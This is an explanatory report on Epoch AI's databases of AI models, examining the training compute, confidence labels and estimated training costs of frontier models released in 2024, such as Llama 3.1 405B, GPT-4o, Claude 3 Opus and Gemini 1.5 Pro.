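# Frontier AI training runs of 2024 in Epoch AI's model databases

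## What do Epoch AI's model databases record?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models. For each model, its staff try to record the amount of computing power, the hardware and the data used in training, what the training cost, and who can use the model. Many AI companies publish little of this, so a good part of the data consists of estimates. Entries for the leading models of 2024 range from nearly complete, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to sparse, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

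### Basic terms and the four models

All four are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and Epoch's staff estimate that each one averages about three-quarters of a word. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. A training run is the whole process of setting the parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two stages in Llama 3.1 405B's training. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across 15.6 trillion tokens of text. In post-training, Meta tuned it to follow instructions and match human preferences.

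Training compute is the total arithmetic in a training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP here is a count, not a speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and treats high-precision and low-precision arithmetic the same. Researchers write the totals as powers of ten, where 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros and 10^25 is a hundred times as large. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly thirteen times as much.

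Developers give the public different kinds of access to their models. With access through an application programming interface (API), outside programmers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, but they can't download the model's parameters. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, also called weights, and run the model on their own machines, although the license may forbid some uses. Epoch AI's *Records*, the field-by-field guide to the database, divides open weights into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. It also has categories for models that the public can use only through a hosted service and for models that the developer never released.

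Google (2024) announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model that handles several kinds of input, on February 15, 2024, and first offered it to developers in a private preview. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which routes each request to a group of smaller networks. Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* dates Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of Anthropic's three Claude 3 models, to March 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and audio, to May 13. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the only one of the four with open weights, on July 23.

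### Epoch AI and its subsets

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected details of hundreds of machine learning models. The group founded the institute after the success of its 2022 paper on trends in training compute, according to the history in Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Donors supply most of its money. The largest donor listed on Epoch AI's *Funders* page is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. The page also lists consultations for the EU AI Office and projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose undisclosed training runs Epoch estimates. Epoch says it considers editorial independence when it chooses partners and discloses any sponsorship. Many records also carry notes that show where a figure came from, so readers can check it more directly.

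The main database is one long table with several overlapping subsets. To get in at all, a model must have reliable documentation, must learn from data, and must exist as a trained system and not just a theoretical proposal. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* guide then sets the tests for a notable model, which needs to pass only one of them:

- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognized benchmark
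- many citations
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- historical significance

Staff can also mark a model as notable at their own discretion.

Training compute alone determines membership in the other two subsets. Large-scale models meet a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, roughly the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Frontier models ranked among the very largest by training compute on the day of their release, so the threshold rises as developers build bigger models. A model can belong to every subset at once, but the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine, is notable for its place in history and falls far below the large-scale threshold.

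Epoch AI's pages conflict on two of these definitions. Frontier means the top 5 models by training compute in the *Records* guide and on the *Downloads* page, which had files from November 2026. It means the top 10 on the main database page and in the overview to *Data on AI Models* (2025), as it stood in June 2026. An April 2025 copy of the data's FAQ used the top 5, so the wording has changed at least once. The citation threshold for notable models is 1,000 on the main page and in the older *Epoch Database Guide*, but 5,000 in the *Inclusion* guide. Anyone counting frontier or notable models would do better to use the flags in the downloadable file, and cite its date, than to apply either definition themselves.

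### The large-scale dataset of April 2024

Epoch launched the large-scale subset as a separate dataset on April 5, 2024. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that threshold but lacked confirmed training details. They tracked these models partly because a US executive order and the EU AI Act had tied reporting duties to training compute. Of the 81 models, 43 came from organizations in the United States and 19 from China, and 69 were language models.

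The search began with benchmark leaderboards, since developers usually test their models on benchmarks and the models with the most compute tend to score highest. On Papers With Code, a site that pairs research papers with their code, the team looked up the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 evaluations and every model with at least a billion parameters. On Hugging Face, a large repository of downloadable models, they searched for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. To find models missed by English-language media, they searched in 15 other languages, using three to six AI keywords in each, and went through the first 100 results per keyword. Chinese searches were among the most productive, and searches on Baidu turned up many large models that Epoch had not known about. The team also read blog posts and press releases from the big labs, though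 not exhaustively, and searched the scholarly literature, which turned up nothing new.

For the unconfirmed list, Rahman and colleagues started with models published since 2022 whose compute they did not know. They dropped fine-tuned versions of other models and any model with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, then removed by hand any that looked too small. This search cannot find secret models, and the team acknowledged that they did not know how many exist. Commercial products posed another problem, because a chatbot may run on its maker's own model or on one rented from OpenAI.

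The first edition of the dataset left out Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the most important models of early 2024, because neither had a compute estimate yet. Both were only weeks old, and Rahman and colleagues mentioned them in a footnote as likely among the largest models to date. Staff later estimated the compute for both from benchmark scores.

Some of Epoch's published counts from this period are inconsistent. The April report gives the number of models above the threshold in 2020 as 11 in its summary but two in its body. The October 22, 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and 94 unconfirmed ones, but later describes all 221 as models "with known compute".

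### Confidence labels

Most records have a label for how far off their numbers may be. Epoch AI defines the three main labels as 90% confidence intervals. Confident means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded value, Likely within a factor of 10, and Speculative within a factor of about 31, which the main database page rounds to 30. Epoch AI adopted these intervals in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. Before that, it defined the labels by how many assumptions its staff had to make.

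A record's label depends on how much Epoch's staff had to assume. The record is Confident if the developer reports compute, parameters and dataset size. It is also Confident if staff have to guess only the utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieved, because this usually falls between 30% and 50% for language models. A record with a larger gap is labeled Likely. For example, MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the small medical model for one week on one chip, but they didn't report the precision of the arithmetic, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch's example of a Speculative record is OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, where the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

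Each record has a single label, which describes the least certain of its three values (compute, parameters and dataset size). Blank values don't count, so a record can be Speculative because of a single number. A few entries don't fit this scheme. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had a compute figure in 2025 but was labeled "Unknown". Epoch AI also has a separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which uses only two grades, "high-precision" and "low-precision". GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are graded "low-precision".

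### Two records side by side

The entries below come from a 2025 snapshot of *Compute-intensive models*, in which the newest models date from February of that year.

| Field | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta AI | OpenAI |
| Publication date | July 23, 2024 | May 13, 2024 |
| Parameters | 405 billion | blank |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.81 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Basis for compute | Meta's paper, plus a check from parameters and tokens | benchmark scores |
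| Dataset size | 15.6 trillion tokens | blank |
| Training hardware | Nvidia H100 | blank |
| Number of chips | 16,384 | blank |
| Confidence | Confident | Speculative |
| Access | open weights (restricted use) | API access |

Llama's record is nearly full because Meta published a long technical paper. The notes include the main license condition, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a separate license from Meta. The few blank fields include the citation count and fine-tuning compute. The dataset field mixes units across models. Llama's entry is 15.6 trillion tokens, but the snapshot still lists Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 6.75 trillion words, converted from 9 trillion tokens, because Epoch's older rules measured language datasets in words. Comparing the two entries directly overstates the difference in dataset size.

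GPT-4o's parameter cell is empty. The note beside it reads "Not known" and gives one indirect hint about size, which is that the model costs half as much to use through the API as GPT-4 Turbo. Another note records that GPT-4o is a new model and not a fine-tuned GPT-4. Of the three labeled quantities, only compute has a number. The records for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are similar, as both are labeled Speculative and have no parameter count and a compute figure inferred from test scores.

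The two compute figures are almost identical, but Llama's is much more reliable. Its label implies a true figure between about 1.3 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the real margin is probably much narrower because Meta reported the number itself. GPT-4o's range runs from about 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The top of that range is more than twice the largest training run known in September 2026, which is hard to believe of a model from May 2024, so the Speculative label is best read as a loose outer bound.

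### How complete the database is

By November 2026 the database had grown to 3,731 models. Epoch AI had recorded a notability criterion for 1,128 of them, flagged 138 as frontier models, and marked 521 as certainly or possibly above 10^23 FLOP. The database listed parameter counts for 2,377 models (64%), training compute for 1,429 (38%), and training cost for 225 (6%). Only 63 had a value for model FLOP utilization, which would help outsiders check a compute estimate from hardware.

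Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin for anything before 2010. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new releases every week and generally aims to add major models within two weeks, though lesser-known ones can take months. The interactive charts show only models for which Epoch has estimated the plotted quantity, so a chart of training compute leaves out more than half of the database. Those omissions are unlikely to be random, because proprietary developers typically don't disclose training details, as Rahman and colleagues found in 2024. A commercial model without those details stays off the chart until Epoch finds enough indirect evidence to estimate its compute.

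## How much computing power trained the 2024 models, and how sure are the figures?

By mid-2025, Epoch had numerical training-compute estimates of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for eleven models released in 2024. The dates, methods and labels below come from the 2025 snapshot of *Compute-intensive models*. Benchmark imputation means staff inferred a model's compute from its test scores.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Method | Confidence label |
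|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13 | 3.8 × 10^25 | benchmark imputation | Speculative |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | reported by Meta; operation counting agrees | Confident |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20 | 3.6 × 10^25, later cut to 2.7 × 10^25 | benchmark imputation | Speculative |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | August 29 | 3.6 × 10^25 | benchmark imputation | Unknown |
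| Grok-2 | xAI | August 13 | 3.0 × 10^25 | xAI's comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok-3 | Confident |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | October 28 | 2.5 × 10^25 | operation counting from unofficial figures | Speculative |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | July 24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | likely hardware, predecessor's compute, a test score | Likely |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 14 | 1.8 × 10^25 | operation counting | Confident |
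| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 4 | 1.6 × 10^25 | benchmark imputation | Speculative |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 15 | 1.6 × 10^25 | benchmark imputation | Speculative |
| GLM-4 (0116) | Zhipu AI | January 17 | 1.2 × 10^25 | operation counting with a guessed model size | Likely |

Three more 2024 models were close to 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list: Mistral Large and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, both at 1.1 × 10^25, and Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25. The figure for Mistral Large is derived from its cost.

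In a later copy of Epoch AI's data, where the newest model dates from September 2025, the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about a quarter lower, and the estimate for Inflection-2.5 has dropped from 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^24. Inflection-2.5's developer had said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch's staff first rounded that up to 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor with a reported 10^25. The estimates for the other ten models in the table are the same, except that GLM-4 (0116) isn't in the later copy, which covers only notable models. The public changelog records changes to the documentation but not to individual estimates, so readers can't look up when or why an estimate changed.

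### The Llama 3.1 405B run

Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest model to check, because Meta published enough to calculate the figure in two ways.

Operation counting starts from the work needed for one token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for the whole run:

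6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This shortcut works for dense models like Llama, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, only the parameters active for each token count, so even a published total size would not be enough. The shortcut also leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with passage length. That part would add about 8% at the 8,192-token passages Meta used for most of the run, based on the layer formulas in Epoch AI's estimation guide.

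Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, but Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is only weak evidence that the figure is right. Another check is to calculate the training time from the hardware. Each of Meta's 16,384 H100 chips has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At about 40% utilization, the cluster performed about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second and needed about 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25.

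The reported chip time is longer than that. Microsoft's catalog page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which carries Meta's description of the models, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, or 78 days on 16,384 chips.

Most of the gap is probably downtime. All the chips work in sync, so a single failure can force the entire job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during one 54-day stretch, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and Meta kept more than 90% of the elapsed time productive. At exactly 90%, 68 days of computing would take 75 days.

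Smaller losses could account for the rest. Utilization fell to 38% when Meta trained on passages of up to 131,072 tokens, and midday heat changed the chips' speed by 1–2%. Some of the chip-hours may also have gone to post-training, which the 3.8 × 10^25 figure does not include.

Neither 68 nor 78 days is the calendar length of the run, because Meta also lists a configuration with only 8,192 chips, at 43% utilization, and any time spent on half the cluster makes the run take more days for the same number of chip-hours. The 54 days were only part of the run, since 16,384 chips at Meta's reported speed could have done at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, even without failures.

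If Meta had published only the chip-hours, an outsider assuming the usual utilization of 30% to 50% would have estimated the run at between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a good estimate by the standards of this database, but it is less precise than calculating the number of operations from parameters and tokens, so Epoch's staff prefer that method when they have the inputs.

### The same formula with weaker inputs

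Nvidia also published the inputs for Nemotron-4 340B, and its 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro uses the same formula, but its inputs are uncertain. They come from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese site for investors, which described models with 500 billion and 800 billion parameters in training. Epoch's staff used the smaller one. According to the post, the company had about 500 terabytes of data and used about 10% of it for training. Staff converted those 50 terabytes to 8.35 trillion tokens and calculated a total of 2.505 × 10^25, which is more precise than the inputs justify. Epoch labels the record Speculative but grades the same estimate "high-precision" in its separate list of models above 10^25. That grade seems to reflect the method rather than the quality of the inputs. The estimate for GLM-4 (0116) has a similar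 problem, because its token count ("ten trillions") comes from the developer but its parameter count of 200 billion is someone else's guess.

Grok-2's "Confident" label also looks generous. xAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its data, but said that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 used around 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch's staff therefore worked backward from an estimate for Grok-3, based on training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. The 2025 snapshot lists Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The later copy lowers that to 3.5 × 10^26 but still lists Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25. Dividing the new Grok-3 figure by 15 would give about 2.3 × 10^25 for Grok-2, which is well within the factor of 3 that the label allows but would move the model down the table.

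### Estimating compute from test scores

Epoch's staff had none of these inputs for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they estimated training compute from test scores, which tend to rise with compute. This method is called benchmark imputation.

Epoch AI's staff collected test scores for the models in question and for models with known compute. The tests included MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each test, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the lowest and highest scores, to show how scores rise with compute. They then read off the compute at which each curve reached, say, GPT-4o's score. The final estimate is the median of the tests' estimates.

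The estimates depend heavily on the choice of reference models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same score from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute used to train a newer one. To limit this error, staff fitted the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Small differences in score can still correspond to large differences in compute. In Meta's comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 83.6 on MMLU and the 405B model scored 87.3. The bigger model used nearly five times as much compute, going by Epoch's figure of 7.9 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B. Between those two scores, each additional point corresponds to roughly 1.5 times the compute. A slightly different prompt can move a score by a point, so the median over many tests is much more reliable than any single test.

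Staff tested the method by leaving out models whose compute they knew, refitting the curves and estimating the missing value. The results were mixed:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

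When staff left out the whole Llama 3 family at once, the estimate for the 405B model came out at 4.6 × 10^25 instead, so the answer for a single model depends noticeably on which others are in the fit. Across all the tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Here is what errors of that size would do to the three imputed figures:

| Model | Recorded estimate (FLOP) | If off by 2.2 times | If off by 5 times |
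|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^25 |

These ranges are much narrower than the factor of 31 that the Speculative label allows, but they are still too wide to rank the models. GPT-4o's estimate is 2.3 times Claude 3 Opus's, about the size of the average error, so the data are only weak evidence that OpenAI used more compute than Anthropic. The test may also understate the method's error, because it could only use models with published training details, and the companies that keep theirs secret may train differently.

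If the imputed figures are biased, they are probably too high. A model trained with a better recipe than the reference models scores higher for the same compute, and the method attributes the higher score to extra compute. DeepSeek-V2 may be an example. Epoch's staff declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model, for this reason. Distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, would have a similar effect.

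Other evidence helps check the estimates for some of the models. Epoch's list describes Claude 3 Opus as "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", whose estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. That fits the imputed 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, although GPT-4's figure is Speculative too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch's staff converted a similar remark about its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which rules out little more than extreme values. The records for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro contain nothing comparable, so those two figures depend almost entirely on the curves.

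Epoch AI warns against using imputed figures to study how test scores depend on compute, because its staff derived those figures by assuming such a relationship. GPT-4o, for example, would appear close to the trend line on a chart because staff used that trend to estimate its compute. The database has a field for the estimation method, so these entries are easy to filter out.

### Did the frontier grow in 2024?

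In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year if training compute kept growing by a factor of 4 each year. That rate was in line with Epoch AI's finding of recent growth by a factor of 4 to 5 each year in several subsets of its data.

The highest estimate for a 2024 release is 3.8 × 10^25, well below 10^26 and less than twice the figure for GPT-4 from March 2023. By these estimates, the largest run of 2024 was smaller than the largest of 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from December, which is recorded at 5.0 × 10^25.

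That comparison is weak, though. Epoch's staff estimated Gemini 1.0 Ultra's figure by combining its test scores with what they call "guesstimates" about Google's hardware, and they label the entry Speculative. If the true value were a quarter lower, Llama 3.1 405B would have set a new record. Some 2024 models have no figure at all. One is OpenAI's o1, which does extra computing while it answers, so its scores can't be compared with those of ordinary models. The data do support the conclusion that publicly known training runs grew little, if at all, between late 2023 and the end of 2024.

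Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released on February 17, 2025, as the first model in the dataset above 10^26, so the projection was off by seven weeks. Even at the lower, revised figure of 3.5 × 10^26, training Grok-3 on its 100,000 chips would have taken about 100 days at 40% utilization. Unless xAI used a larger cluster, it must have done much of the computing in 2024. From Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok-3, the recorded maximum grew 7 to 9 times in a little over 14 months, which is faster than 4 times a year, so the pause was less significant than it appears from calendar-year 2024 alone.

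Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the best models had shrunk by roughly a factor of ten since GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters. His evidence was mostly speed and price, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. From these figures and a model of serving costs, Erdil guessed that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion.

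Erdil's main explanation is demand. After ChatGPT took off, companies were spending heavily on running their models as well as on training them, and it became worthwhile to train a smaller model on more data than would be optimal for training alone. He also thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. Amodei has denied this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other causes on Erdil's list are:

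- a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained on
- models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes fast and cheap output more valuable
- synthetic data, where developers spend compute on generating better training text instead of on a larger model

A smaller model can take more compute to train if it is trained on more data. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Epoch's estimates for them are 8.1 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because Meta used far more data for the second. The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP imputed to GPT-4o. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would need about 32 trillion tokens to use that much compute, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. If GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active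 parameters, it would need even more. Training on that much data is possible, but the amount required is another reason to suspect that the imputed figure is on the high side.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that the big companies put a lot of compute into experiments with training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a lab wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run. This compute doesn't show up in any one model's record, so a company's total use could have kept growing while its largest run did not.

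Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. He gave about 80% odds that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Those models' parameter counts are also mostly secret, but some of the training runs were certainly larger. The later copy of Epoch's data lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the 6.4 × 10^25 in the mid-2025 list.

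Grok 4, released in July 2025, still held the record for training compute in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. At the long-run growth rate in that summary, about 5 times a year, the largest run would have been more than six times as large as Grok 4's by then. Either the largest runs stopped growing at that pace, or developers have done runs that large without releasing enough information for Epoch to estimate their size.

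## What did the 2024 training runs cost?

Estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, mainly because they measure different things. The $40 million figure covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, while the $800 million figure is the price of buying all the hardware. Figures for the 2024 models have the same ambiguity, and there isn't enough public information about GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to calculate their costs properly by any measure.

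### Amortized cost and cloud-price cost

The standard methods for estimating these costs come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers 41 models that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. All 41 were released before 2024.

Amortized cost treats a chip as an asset that loses value as better chips appear. Its purchase price includes a share of the server and of the network that links the servers. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value at the rate at which performance per dollar improves, so a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately:

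value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly depreciation rate. The cost of electricity, including cooling, is added separately.

Cloud-price cost is simpler:

chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues normally use the price for a three-year rental, even for short runs, because the quotes they requested showed that customers can negotiate well below the list price. The resulting estimates still average about twice the amortized cost. Most leading developers own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company, so the amortized cost is usually closer to what they pay.

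GPT-4's amortized cost is $40 million. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University, gives a cost of $79 million at cloud prices. The $800 million for the hardware is easy to reproduce. An Nvidia A100 chip cost about $15,000 in 2020, and adding its share of the server and network roughly doubles that to $30,600. Epoch's record lists 25,000 of these chips, which comes to $766 million. Most of that isn't a cost of GPT-4, because the chips remained useful afterward, but it shows roughly how much capital the run required up front.

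The gap is much wider for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at $30 million amortized and $192 million at cloud prices. Google trained it on its own TPU chips, which it rents out but doesn't sell, so there is no purchase price to start from. Cottier and colleagues used a middle value between a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 per chip and the $12,100 that a comparable chip would sell for. Their 90% interval for amortized costs runs from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate for TPUs, and from 0.3 to 4 times for other chips. It isn't clear whether GPT-4 or Gemini cost more to train, since GPT-4 has the higher amortized cost and Gemini the higher cost at cloud prices.

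Few developers publish both their hardware use and their total bill, so either method is hard to test. One exception is OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million at cloud prices and $0.7 million amortized.

### The published estimates for 2024

The AI Index, working with Epoch, gives dollar figures for only three of the large 2024 models, all based on cloud prices and adjusted for inflation. Dividing each figure by the model's chip-hours gives the implied hourly price of an H100, the chip listed for all three.

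| Model | Cost in the AI Index | Chip-hours | Implied price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | $170 million | 30.8 million, reported by Meta | $5.51 |
| Grok-2 | $107 million | 27.7 million, from estimated compute at 30% utilization | $3.86 |
| Mistral Large | $41 million | 10.5 million, from the reported cost | $3.90 |

These prices look high. In a later analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour and described $2 as the general industry trend. At $2, the Llama run would have cost $62 million. The $170 million figure also implies a noticeably higher hourly price than the other two figures do for the same chip. Epoch may have used a different list price for Llama, or more chip-hours than Meta reported. Meta trains on its own clusters, so the run probably cost it well under $170 million.

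Epoch AI's database defines training cost as amortized hardware plus energy, in 2023 dollars, but the cost field is blank for most models. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, Epoch's $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is nine times the cost of training "Meta Llama 3". If that means the 405B model, the comparison implies that Epoch's estimate for it is about $54 million.

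A rough calculation with Cottier and colleagues' formula supports this. The AI Index's figures for the H100's speed and its speed per dollar imply a price of about $45,000, which seems to include the server. Networking raises that to about $55,000, and depreciation before the run would have lowered it to about $37,500. Over 30.84 million chip-hours, the hardware would have lost about $43 million in value. The AI Index puts the cluster's power draw at 25.3 megawatts. At three-quarters of that for 78 days, the run would have used about 36 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $3 million to $7 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $46 million to $50 million, less than a third of the AI Index's figure.

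Grok-2's cost is less certain than Llama's because its chip-hours are unknown. The $107 million figure presumably depends on Epoch's compute estimate, which staff inferred from Grok-3.

Epoch's staff estimated Mistral Large's training compute from its reported cost, so the two figures are not independent. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* start from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mistral spent less than €20 million on training. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, suggested on social media that this would buy about 10 million H100-hours if Mistral had rented from the cloud company Scaleway at €1.90 an hour. Epoch's staff took €20 million as the actual cost, assumed 30% utilization and calculated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

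The compute estimate depends on the assumed price per chip-hour and utilization. It would be 7 × 10^24 FLOP at €3 per chip-hour, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. The AI Index's $41 million is nearly double the reported €20 million, apparently because Epoch converted euros into chip-hours at one price and chip-hours into dollars at another. Mistral Large's cost divided by its compute therefore reflects Epoch's assumptions and isn't independent evidence of what training cost per FLOP in 2024.

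### Models with no comparable estimate

Both formulas need the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. The records for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro's record lists Google's TPU v4 as the hardware, but not how many chips Google used or for how long. According to the AI Index, competition has led companies to disclose less about how they train their models.

It is still possible to turn a compute estimate into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

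cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training on H100s at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour costs about $14 million for every 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, GPT-4o's imputed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $53 million, and Claude 3 Opus's 1.6 × 10^25 about $22 million. These figures are uncertain because the compute is imputed and the chip, utilization and price are guesses. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, which would cost $14 million to $70 million at the same rate.

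The best public statement about the cost of a closed 2024 model is still Amodei's "few $10M's" remark about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he called a mid-sized model. He declined to give an exact number. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, Epoch's original compute estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $38 million to $76 million, and its revised estimate of 2.7 × 10^25 would cost $28 million to $57 million. Both are plausible, though the revised figure fits the remark a little better. The comparison assumes that Anthropic used H100s and that Amodei meant the cost of renting them for the final run. If he also counted experiments, the final run was cheaper and the compute estimate is more likely to be too high.

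### Costs outside the final run

All these figures cover only the run that produced the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They base this on limited but varied evidence. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to its compute. OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the main run. BLOOM's developers, who released their open model in 2022, used about 63% of their compute on smaller models.

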